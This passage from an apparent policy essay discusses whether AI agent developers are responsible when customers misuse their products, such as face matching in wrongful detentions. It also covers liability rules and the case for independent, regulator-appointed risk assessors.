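By the same reasoning, the hypothetical developer would probably contribute to wrongful detentions if it sold face matching to an agency known for careless arrests. If an agency bought the agent to schedule appointments but secretly used it to choose targets, the developer would at first be only directly linked to any resulting harm. It should suspend the account once it found out, and if it did nothing, it could become a contributor.

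Computer Weekly reports that Amnesty International has already applied this standard to Palantir and Babel Street, which sell tools used in US immigration enforcement, and criticised their due diligence as inadequate. Since January 2026, California has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that it caused the harm autonomously (Srinivasan, 2026). But Srinivasan also notes that EU rules, which divide duties between a system's provider and its deployer, leave gaps when an agent does something its designers did not anticipate.

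The objection therefore holds only if the developer took reasonable care and could not have foreseen the misuse. Developers can claim this defence more easily when an agent acts in unexpected ways, which is another reason to keep a record of what the agent did and when the developer found out.

### Who controls the assessor?

The hypothetical developer picks the five harms, estimates the numbers, runs the tests and decides what the results mean. It could estimate that only 40 people would suffer wrongful detention, or leave out the immigration use. Consultation and publication make either harder, but outsiders can't easily correct estimates that depend on private usage data and an unreleased agent.

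The threat of lawsuits may make the problem worse. Ramakrishnan argues in the *Yale Journal on Regulation* that liability can discourage frontier developers from investigating and disclosing new risks. A developer that tests for stalking risks and finds one has created evidence against itself. At the session recorded by Digital Watch, Kakkar suggested that companies may assess themselves more honestly when a bad finding does not automatically bring a penalty.

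Removing liability would protect developers that investigate honestly, but also those that don't. Ramakrishnan instead wants government institutions or neutral experts to have the power to check that developers investigate and reduce risks properly. A regulator could choose the assessor, give it access to the agent before release and let it publish everything except details that would help someone do harm. The law could then punish developers for hiding or ignoring a serious finding without punishing them for the finding itself.

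The strongest objection to leaving the review to the developer is that a company that invites an independent assessor can usually also limit what the assessor sees, or stop inviting one. Some companies may accept outside review voluntarily, and Anthropic already lets its Long-Term Benefit Trust approve outside reviewers of its risk reports. But only a law or an enforceable contract could reliably prevent a company from restricting or ending such a review.
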